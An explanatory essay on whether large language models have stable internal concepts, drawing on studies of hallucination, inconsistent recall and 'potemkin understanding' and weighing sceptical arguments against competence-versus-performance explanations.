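# Whether language models have stable internal concepts, and what hallucination and inconsistent recall show

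## What it means for a language model to have a stable concept

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a poem. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but they fail in ways one would not expect of a fluent writer. A model may use a term in one sense early in a conversation and in another sense later. It may also make up a birthday or the title of a dissertation and state it in the same tone as a true one. Some critics infer from these failures that language models have no stable concepts, only a facility with words. Others attribute the failures to causes that have little to do with concepts. A third group holds that stability is a matter of degree and that people's concepts are not fully stable either.

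Whether language models have stable concepts depends partly on what counts as a concept and where in the model one looks for it. In the broad sense relevant to this dispute, a concept is whatever lets a system treat many different cases as cases of one thing and reason about them accordingly. For example, someone with the concept of a haiku can tell haikus from other short poems, including poems nobody has seen before.

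### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show how. The program turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a chain of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" can draw on "New" but not on "is". Then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. From the last token's vector in the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text for each new token.

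The program usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman. The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the arithmetic no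 longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 texts were identical. The original texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so two runs can differ in their words without differing in what they assert. Evidence about concepts therefore requires comparing the meanings of answers, which is harder than comparing strings.

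### Where a concept could reside

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all this computation. In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have been more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the internet produces most of the model's fluency. A later stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights again, often using people's ratings of answers. The weights hold everything the model learned in training. They normally stay fixed once a company has released the model, so a conversation does not change them.

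Activations, such as the vectors in the New Orleans example, are the numbers the model computes while it reads or writes a particular text. They depend on both the weights and the text. Servers save some of them between rounds to avoid repeating work, but the program could always recompute them from the text.

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, compares it to a working memory. The input for each turn consists of the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens of it. Accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. With older Claude models, the software removes the reasoning that the model wrote out before its earlier answers. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can also replace its early part with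 a summary, which may drop details, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The "memory" that some chatbots keep between conversations is also text, which the model writes as notes and the software later puts back into the context.

A concept could be stored in the weights, in the activations or in the text of the conversation. If a model has the concept of a haiku, that concept is stored in the weights, and some trace of it should appear in the activations whenever the text requires it. A concept that a user introduces mid-conversation cannot enter the weights. Its only lasting record is the text, so the model has to recover it from there, through attention, whenever it uses the word for it.

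Two examples show the difference, and the first is made up. On turn 2 of a conversation about planning an office move, a user defines a "tarvel" as a task that two people must approve before it begins. The model uses the word correctly for a while. On turn 12, with the definition still in the conversation, the user asks for a list of the tarvels, and the model lists the tasks that two people will carry out together, none of which needs anybody's approval.

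*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 11 May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for the day and month, and only if the model knew. In three separate attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. When the group asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong.

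Both examples are cases of inconsistent recall, in which a model gives different accounts of the same term, choice or fact although nothing relevant has changed. But the model had learned the meaning of "tarvel" in the conversation and could still read it, whereas it had probably never learned the birthday. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of why training leads a model to produce a date anyway. The two failures may need different explanations, and a remedy for one may not fix the other, as a longer context would not supply a missing birthday.

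### An ability or something inside

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out the main positions, two of which bear directly on language models. According to one, a concept is an ability. To have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett gave a reason not to explain this ability by an inner symbol. If understanding a word consisted in having an inner symbol for it, we would still have to explain what it is to understand the symbol.

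In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) test a model's grasp of a concept by checking whether it can define the concept, classify examples, generate new ones under given constraints, and edit an example so that it becomes or stops being an instance of the concept. Formally, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f from X, the set of all strings relevant to the concept, to {0, 1}, which marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. On this approach, a haiku is a concept because rules decide which poems qualify, while the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is not, because nothing general follows from it.

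That distinction somewhat weakens the birthday example. The model was asked for a fact, Kalai's birthday, which involves the concept *birthday*. All three answers were days of the year in the requested format, as they would be from someone who had that concept. The model gave the wrong dates and did not heed the words "if you know".

The rival view is that a concept is an internal representation, something inside the thinker that stands for cats, say, and helps cause thoughts and actions about them. This is the default view in cognitive science. Its defenders object that the ability view explains little about mental processes, and that an ability to sort cats from dogs surely depends on something inside the sorter. Daniel Dennett challenged the representational view with the example of chess programs. It can make sense to describe a program as thinking that it is good to get the queen out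 early, even though nothing in its code represents that rule. Similarly, a language model might handle haikus well without any single pattern of activations that stands for haikus, or it might contain such a pattern but not use it. Evidence of the ability is therefore not necessarily evidence of the representation, or vice versa.

Engineers often call any activation a representation, which makes it trivial to claim that a model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. In Harding's example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across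 the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and can represent the wrong one. To test it, the researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the part of speech from the activations, and then intervenes on that information. If erasing the information worsens the model's performance, the model was using it, and if correcting the information removes the mistake, the misclassification explains the mistake.

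A standard based on information alone would be too weak. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms over the eyes, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone gives no grounds for calling the reach an error. Whether error belongs among the conditions is disputed, however. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain behaviour by themselves and so need not be diagnostic criteria. This dispute makes little difference to the tarvel case, because the user's definition fixes what the word means, and the list on turn 12 is wrong by that definition on any theory of misrepresentation. The requirement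 that the model use the pattern matters far more, because without it almost anything a probe can read would count as a concept.

### Four tests of stability

A stable concept keeps the same content across wordings, tasks and turns of a conversation, and has the same effects on behaviour each time. Herrmann and Levinstein provide a good part of what one needs to make this testable. Their subject is narrower, namely what it would take for a model to have something like beliefs, and they propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Three of these carry over to concepts with small changes. Accuracy does not, since a concept can be stable and wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues mention a person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, which is just what one would expect of a stable concept with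 a mistake in it. The tests are these:

1. *Wordings.* A change of phrasing that preserves the meaning should not change the content. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is a cup to the right of a dog, which is also a dog to the left of a cup.
2. *Tasks.* Defining, sorting, producing and correcting examples should all reveal the same interpretation f. A model that defines a haiku as 5-7-5 and then accepts a 5-8-5 poem as one has no single f.
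3. *Turns.* The content should persist through a conversation unless something, such as a new definition from the user, gives a reason to change it.
4. *Causal effect.* Some internal pattern should carry the concept, and changing that pattern on purpose should change the output in the predicted way, in one setting as in another.

A model can appear to fail the test of wordings because the probe is at fault. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers had trained to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. On a dataset of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When the dataset included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The model may have had no consistent way of representing truth, but it is at least as likely that the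 probes were detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

A test of whether a concept is stable across tasks is too strict if it requires a model to give the same information every time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the body of information that a thinker attaches to it. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep them as pets call up different information but use the same concept of a bird. Likewise, a model that mentions feathers in one answer and migration in another has not changed its concept, as it would have if it had started classifying bats as birds.

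The test of whether a concept stays the same across turns has the least theoretical support. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must hold steady over time, and they note that philosophers agree much more about consistency at a single moment than about consistency over time. They allow that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, so that new information does not generally displace what was there before. This requirement is easier to defend for a term that a user has expressly defined than for beliefs in general, because a definition that stops applying after ten turns has not served its purpose.

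Testing whether a concept is stable across wordings, tasks and turns requires only prompting the model, but testing whether it has a causal effect requires access to the activations. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. The researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its earlier recommendation depended on that activation. Language models are easier to study than people in this respect, since nobody can edit a human thought and rerun the conversation. Philosophers who regard concepts as abilities could be satisfied with the first three tests, but those who regard them as representations will want the causal test as well.

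In the tarvel case the model fails the test of turns, and asking it on turn 13 what a tarvel is would reveal something about how it fails. If it repeats the original definition word for word, then the definition was available all along and the model failed to apply it. Linguists would call this a failure of performance, meaning what a system does on an occasion, which need not be a failure of competence, meaning what it is able to do. If the model instead defines a tarvel as a task for two people, the new sense has displaced the old one more thoroughly. Herrmann and Levinstein expect their criteria to hold by degrees, and so do the tests adapted from them, since a model can pass on most wordings and fail on a few.

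### What counts as a hallucination

In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies the word to text that is fluent and seems reasonable but has no basis in fact. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Together, these definitions make a hallucination a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. Spelling mistakes and short stories that the user asked for do not count. When a model cannot produce the correct answer, it can abstain by answering "I don't know" instead of hallucinating.

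Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used to judge it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose context includes a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When the user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge will not, because it is true. The term began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and later spread to factual errors of every kind. The paper brings these uses together by requiring anyone who speaks of hallucination to state a reference world W, which determines what is true, and a policy P, which determines which source takes precedence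 when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination relative to W and P if and only if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard.

This permits a clean separation. A summary that reports a company as beating analysts' forecasts, when the article it summarises reports a shortfall, conflicts with the supplied text. The answer that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 conflicts with the world, since Jon Fosse won it. The list of tarvels conflicts with supplied text, and the three birthdays conflict with the world. (The technical terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are a poor guide here. In work on summaries an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source does not support, and it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use the word for claims that contradict the training data or external reality.)

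Liu and colleagues also describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, but their formal definition covers only the claims in the output. A model might have an accurate record of what "tarvel" means and still produce the wrong list. The claim that a false sentence reflects a false or missing representation inside the model is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

Some writers would drop the word "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing. Many of them prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that fill gaps. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that people who confabulate do not intend to deceive and typically believe what they say. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more accurate metaphor can help people understand the models, and *Black Box Warning* suggests that doctors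 will recognise the errors more readily under the clinical name. The US standards institute NIST uses "confabulation" in its list of the risks of generative AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). NIST also records a complaint, which the security-standards body HITRUST quotes, that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both make the software sound human. The same complaint seems to apply to "confabulation", since it names a disorder of human memory.

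A narrower use of the word is better. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Given identical instructions, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text gives the same wrong answer each time, and the cause is different. The birthday answers are confabulations in this sense, and they are also fabrications, which are hallucinations whose details the model makes up instead of repeating an error it has read.

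*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* argues that incompatible answers to one factual question indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". This is a reasonable conclusion about the birthday, because a model that gave one date a probability close to 1 would be unlikely to produce three different dates in three attempts. But concluding that the model lacks stable concepts is a much larger step, since the missing belief concerns only one man's birthday.

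## The view that these failures show missing concepts

Sceptics take that larger step because the failures reach well beyond birthdays. A model may explain an idea correctly and then apply it as though it had never read the explanation. A teacher who hears a pupil define a prime number, and then finds 9 on the pupil's list of primes, suspects that the pupil has learned a sentence without the idea. Sceptics reason about language models in much the same way. Their argument has four steps:

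1. A system with a stable concept defines it, applies it and judges examples of it by one standard, unless something gives it a reason to change the standard.
2. Language models often define a concept by one standard and apply or judge it by another, although nothing has given them a reason to.
3. The lack of a stable concept explains this mismatch better than anything else does.
4. So language models lack stable concepts, at least where the mismatch occurs.

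Step 1 follows almost directly from the meaning of "stable", but it must allow for some errors, since anyone who has a concept will sometimes misapply it. Step 2 has to be tested by experiment. The argument depends mostly on step 3. The pupil may have been careless or misread the question, and both explanations have counterparts in a model. The qualification in step 4 matters because a model that mishandles slant rhymes may still be consistent about mammals.

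A separate argument, based on invented facts, is that a system that represented a person, and not just the kind of sentence written about people, would detect when it had no information about that person's birthday. Models give a date anyway, so on this view they do not represent people at all. The argument does not depend on inconsistency, since it would apply equally to a model that gave the same invented birthday every time.

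### A bag of map pieces

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, describes what might be missing from language models in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things", What Do I Mean By That?* (November 2025). He wrote the post with what he calls his "LLM skeptic hat" on, so it explores a view without fully endorsing it. He starts from the impression, formed while using the models, that they lack something one could reasonably call understanding, and he expects that impression to hold even if all his explanations of it are wrong.

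Wentworth imagines someone who photographs many small pieces of a world map, such as the area around Rhode Island or a patch of the Pacific, then forgets the map and keeps only the photographs. Wentworth suggests that a smart human-like mind would put the photographs back together into one map, while a mind like a language model's would leave them separate. It could chain three or four photographs together to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and guess that the continents had drifted apart. It also wouldn't notice if the pieces could not fit together.

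Wentworth's evidence comes from asking models for mathematical proofs. They commonly define a symbol to mean one thing and later make an assumption about it that fits only a different meaning. He compares this to a crystal with two regions, each regular in itself, whose patterns clash where they meet. The model continues without revising either part of the proof to fit the other. Ideally, Wentworth would start from an intuitive picture of why a claim is true and translate it into mathematics, which makes the parts agree more or less automatically. He therefore takes clashing parts as "pretty strong evidence" that no single picture guided the proof, much as a chatbot hosting a game of twenty questions may have no object in mind at the start.

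Wentworth has doubts about this view. Larger models assemble larger consistent pieces, and he thinks this is a decent argument that they may end up working like human minds, although the improvement looks painfully slow to him. Playing devil's advocate, he replies that people notice and fix inconsistencies as they go, without first needing a brain three times the size, though he is not very confident in this reply.

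Several readers of the post rejected the contrast with people. One recalled a video game player who advised building a certain item as soon as possible, then later posted a build order with that item near the bottom. Another wrote that such mistakes are common in proofs by undergraduates and professional mathematicians. The same reader pointed out that users constantly restart and rewind a chatbot, and that a person who had the same debate a hundred times with no memory of the earlier rounds would look shallow too.

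Even if Wentworth's description is accurate, it mostly describes a failure to connect concepts rather than a lack of them. Each photograph in the bag is a good picture of its own part of the map, so a mind with such a bag would have a concept of Rhode Island but no view of how Rhode Island relates to everything else. The proofs are more relevant, because a symbol that changes meaning halfway through has not stayed stable across the text. But a symbol such as *x* has only the meaning that the proof gave it a few lines earlier. Like "tarvel", it exists only in the context, and a model could lose track of it while keeping a firm concept of a prime number. One reader proposed a remedy: keep a running list of every definition, show it to the model each time, and have the model check its answer against it. The reader doubted that this would work, but if it did, it would show that the model had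 lacked only reliable access to the definition. Wentworth gives no counts, so his post does not establish how often symbols shift, and his observations concern the models of 2025.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues provide measurements. They begin with how schools test people. An examiner can't check a pupil's judgment of every possible poem, so he or she asks a few questions and infers the rest. They argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, which a good exam rules out.

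The formal version compares an interpretation f, which marks strings as valid or invalid, with the correct one, f*. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people may have and F_l the set that language models may have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions in S correctly must understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but still misinterprets the concept, so that f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S and yet f ≠ f*. Each string on which f and f* differ is a *potemkin*, named after the sham façades of Potemkin villages. Exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models and people can interpret a concept in the same set of ways (F_l = F_h). One clear case of potemkin understanding shows that a given set of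 keystone questions is not a valid test of models.

In their opening example, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote words that did not rhyme where the scheme required a rhyme. When asked, it seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme.

The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. It covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium (a choice of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Where a model had the definition right, they went on to three kinds of task:

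- *Classifying.* For the biases, the model judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists settled the right answer.
- *Generating.* The model might have to produce an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- *Editing.* One task was to supply the missing part of a haiku.

The failure rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rates for generating (0.23) and editing (0.29), and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest for classifying (0.47). The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

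A potemkin could come from one settled misunderstanding or from several conflicting ones, and only conflicting ones would make the concept unstable. To distinguish between these, Mancoridis and colleagues tested for what they call incoherence. They asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance. On a scale where 0 means that a model's answers always matched what it had been asked to write and 1 means that they matched no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, and o3-mini scored 0.03.

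A further procedure extended this self-grading to ordinary exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had tried to introduce a subtle error. In the published example, a model correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but does not agree with this answer when grading it. The overall rate of unexpected grades was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means chance. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that when a grade is unexpected, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and that the procedure misses every case in which a model approves its own wrong answer.

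### What the failure rates measure

Some of these figures are ordinary error rates, and others are error rates that have been doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for yes-or-no questions because random guessing gets half of them right. The potemkin rate on those tests is therefore 2 × (1 − accuracy). A model would score 0.55, on average, if it guessed on 55% of the questions and knew the answers to the rest. The researchers did not double the error rates for generating and editing, which have no comparable chance level.

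| Test | Reported rate | Doubled? | Wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | Yes | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | Yes | 11% |
| Self-grading | 0.62 | Yes | 31% |

Classifying therefore looks like the worst of the three main tasks, although it had the fewest errors. Halving every figure would understate some of the other failure rates. For example, Gemini 2.0's rate of 1.00 for generating examples from game theory means that all its attempts failed.

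The errors also vary with the subject in ways that have little to do with whether a model has the concept. With the doubling undone, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory and 41% of those involving biases. One can calculate whether a table of payoffs contains a Nash equilibrium, but psychologists can disagree about whether the writer of a Reddit post is catastrophising, which is why the study needed a majority vote. Claude 3.5 departed from the majority on 31% of these posts, yet the psychologists found no errors when it generated and edited examples of the same biases. In game theory, one generation task required a game in which the first player chooses among three actions with given probabilities and a named action is the second player's best response. A model may understand what a best response is and still get the arithmetic wrong. Game theory also supplied 630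 of the 791 edits, so the editing figure of 0.40 reflects game theory far more than poems.

The comparison with people matters more than these points. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give the combinations of answers they observed, but they did not test people on the same tasks. They rely instead on selected errors that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the failed rhyme, but much less so as a general claim that a correct definition guarantees correct use, since students routinely memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this when they say that one might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula before seeing the student apply it a few times. A proper baseline would measure how often people who can define the 32 concepts fail the other tasks. If these people misclassified,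 say, 20% of the examples, then a rate of 28% among models would be weak evidence that models lack something people have.

### Two concepts or one unreliable judgement

The incoherence test at least partly avoids both difficulties. It compares a model only with itself, so it needs no expert labels, and under step 1 of the sceptic's argument, any system with a stable concept, human or not, should agree with itself. This makes the test the study's best evidence for step 2. It is not yet evidence for step 3, because a model could disagree with itself for a more ordinary reason.

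Suppose that GPT-4o has a single concept of slant rhyme but slips with probability *e* each time it writes or judges an example, and that the slips are independent. The example and the judgement will then conflict with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), since a conflict requires exactly one slip. With *e* = 0.2, the conflict rate is 0.32, which matches GPT-4o's score of 0.64 because the score is twice the conflict rate. One concept applied unreliably would therefore produce the same score as two conflicting concepts. Repeating the test would help to distinguish these explanations, because random slips should vary between runs, whereas a second concept should lead to the same verdict every time.

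Every model in the earlier study, which Mancoridis and colleagues presented in July 2025, had been released by early that year. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extends the idea of the incoherence test to later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none of which is current any more. It does not rerun the old benchmark. In each of its 12 tests, a model is asked to produce something with a specified property and then to judge whether the result has it. The tests covered ten models and 491 concepts.

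Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of these tests five times each with identical prompts and settings. On average, 92% of a test's runs gave that test's majority result. The figure was 88% for tests where the majority result was a disagreement. If each of those results had been a fair coin flip, the figure would have been about 69%. The sceptic can therefore fairly say that most of the disagreements are systematic rather than random slips.

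Even systematic disagreement need not come from two concepts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give an example of a concept and list attributes that the example really has. It later rejected its own lists 61% of the time. When it instead had to include at least one false attribute, it confirmed the flaw every time. A single, very strict standard for accepting a list would produce both results. The attributes may also be too vague for a firm verdict. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line in a football stadium as "frequently observed" and "strategically important", among other things, and then said that not all the listed attributes applied. Mancoridis and Hitzig themselves say more work is needed to separate consistency from a model's general tendency to answer yes.

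Other results are harder for defenders of the models to explain. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above" as an option, and then answers the new question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a wide margin of error, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. When it failed, either it had not rewritten the question as instructed or it could not solve the new version, even though it had answered the original correctly.

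GPT-4o was the least coherent of the nine models in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study it came close to perfect agreement on several of the tests about examples and attributes. The two studies used different concepts, and the later one excluded questions for which a model could not name a concept, as well as multiple-choice questions that it got wrong. The same model can therefore appear coherent or incoherent depending on the concepts and the prompts. This fits the claim that some of GPT-4o's concepts are unstable much better than the claim that it has none.

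The two kinds of self-grading in the 2025 study do not agree well either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had by far the worst incoherence scores, but they were among the best three models on the exam questions, with Claude 3.5 first. o3-mini had the best incoherence score, but its rate of 0.66 on the exam questions was slightly worse than average. If both procedures measured how stable a model's concepts are, they should rank the models more similarly.

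DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had low incoherence scores, are both reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, but R1's incoherence score was 0.04 and V3's was 0.13. The further training changed R1's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out steps, but it suggests that some of the disagreement came from how a model used what it had already learned. R1 still failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the edits. A model that is often wrong but nearly always consistent looks more like one with stable but faulty concepts than like one with no concepts.

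Another result from Mancoridis and Hitzig bears on step 3. If a model that contradicts itself about a concept lacks that concept, it should also make more mistakes with it. Their study compared models' self-consistency on 49 medical concepts with how often the models repeated errors that clinicians had identified as genuine. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the errors. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors involving that concept (the estimated coefficient was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.33). This estimate is rough, because the score for each model and concept rests on only 12 tests, and it does not exclude a link. But there was no sign of the extra mistakes that missing concepts should cause.

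### Gaps that a model does not notice

The argument from invented facts assumes that a system which represents a thing would notice when it had no information about it. But storing information and keeping track of what is stored are different abilities. Someone who confabulates a birthday does not notice the gap in their memory, yet nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a birthday. A model might also register that it lacks a date and supply one anyway, because training made answering more probable than admitting ignorance. The sceptic therefore needs some reason to think that a model could not register the gap.

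*Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, develops a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in June 2025 that language models hallucinate because "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is what a sentence asserts, for example that Paris is the capital of France, and it can be true or false. To produce only true claims, the article argues, a model must be able to represent truth, and to do that it must represent propositions. But language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and are trained to produce probable continuations, so on this account the truth of a claim does not affect whether they write it. When the training text does not contain the answer, they confabulate, which here means asserting with apparent certainty something that was never in that text.

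The article distinguishes this "truth representation problem" from a "truth source problem", which is that training text contains falsehoods and nothing reliably marks the true parts. Cleaner text would help only with the source problem, because a model trained only on truths could still recombine their parts into a falsehood. The article proposes representing simple propositions directly in the model's basic layer of vectors. It describes this as a necessary step but does not claim that it would end hallucination.

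This argument depends heavily on what counts as representing a proposition. The article requires a discrete unit that has a truth value or a probability and can be found and changed independently of other units. Training or some other mechanism must also link the unit to a checkable state of affairs. The article cites an experiment by De Cao and colleagues as evidence that models have no such units. They studied a model that named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. When they corrected the answer to Windhoek, the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

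This result shows that facts share storage in the model, so changing one can disturb another. It does not show that the facts are absent. The requirement of independence may also be too strong, since a person who discovers that a friend lied about one matter will revise beliefs about several others. It is also doubtful that truthful output implies a representation of truth. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without representing any of them as true, because its circuits follow the rules of arithmetic. A language model that answers open questions may well need more than a calculator does, but whether its activations distinguish true statements from false ones is an empirical question, and the article describes its argument as conceptual.

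The article agrees with the philosopher David Chalmers that current models represent concepts as vectors, so it does not support the conclusion that models lack concepts. It also agrees with him that a cluster of concepts is not a proposition. On this account, a model could have the concepts of France, Paris and a capital city without having the thought that Paris is the capital of France. Such a model would lack beliefs, but its concepts could be as stable as a person's.

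## The view that the failures have other causes

Defenders of the models mostly accept that the failures happen, but they reject step 3 of the sceptic's argument, that the lack of a stable concept best explains them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call inferring a missing capacity from a failed task the "robustness strategy". They allow that this can be good reasoning, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity intact. One of their examples is the difficulty models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. That lack of access would then explain the wrong count better than an inability to count would.

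### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin does not know the language.

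Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the way developmental psychologists treat infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists had them watch puppet shows, which require no handling, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, because they had expected the objects to fall.

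Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge", which is contentious when applied to machines, and distinguish performance from competence instead. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to question whether a language model's successes show competence, while treating its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

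Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of outside cause that can make a competent model fail. The first is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The second is too little computation. An experimental model that can repeat its internal steps was told that someone making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars, and had to say what was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The third is interference between mechanisms. A small network trained on clock arithmetic had formed a general method for adding, but it kept making mistakes with new sums until further training removed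 the answers it had memorised.

### Success after a single change

In each of these cases, a model fails at a task, then succeeds once a researcher changes one condition without supplying the concept. The weights are the same both times, so the model already had the concept and failed to access it the first time. Psychologists call such a difference in performance between two conditions a dissociation.

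Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people study lists of words that belonged to named categories. People recalled more of the words when the test supplied the category names. Many words that they could not recall without the names were therefore in memory, "available" but not "accessible".

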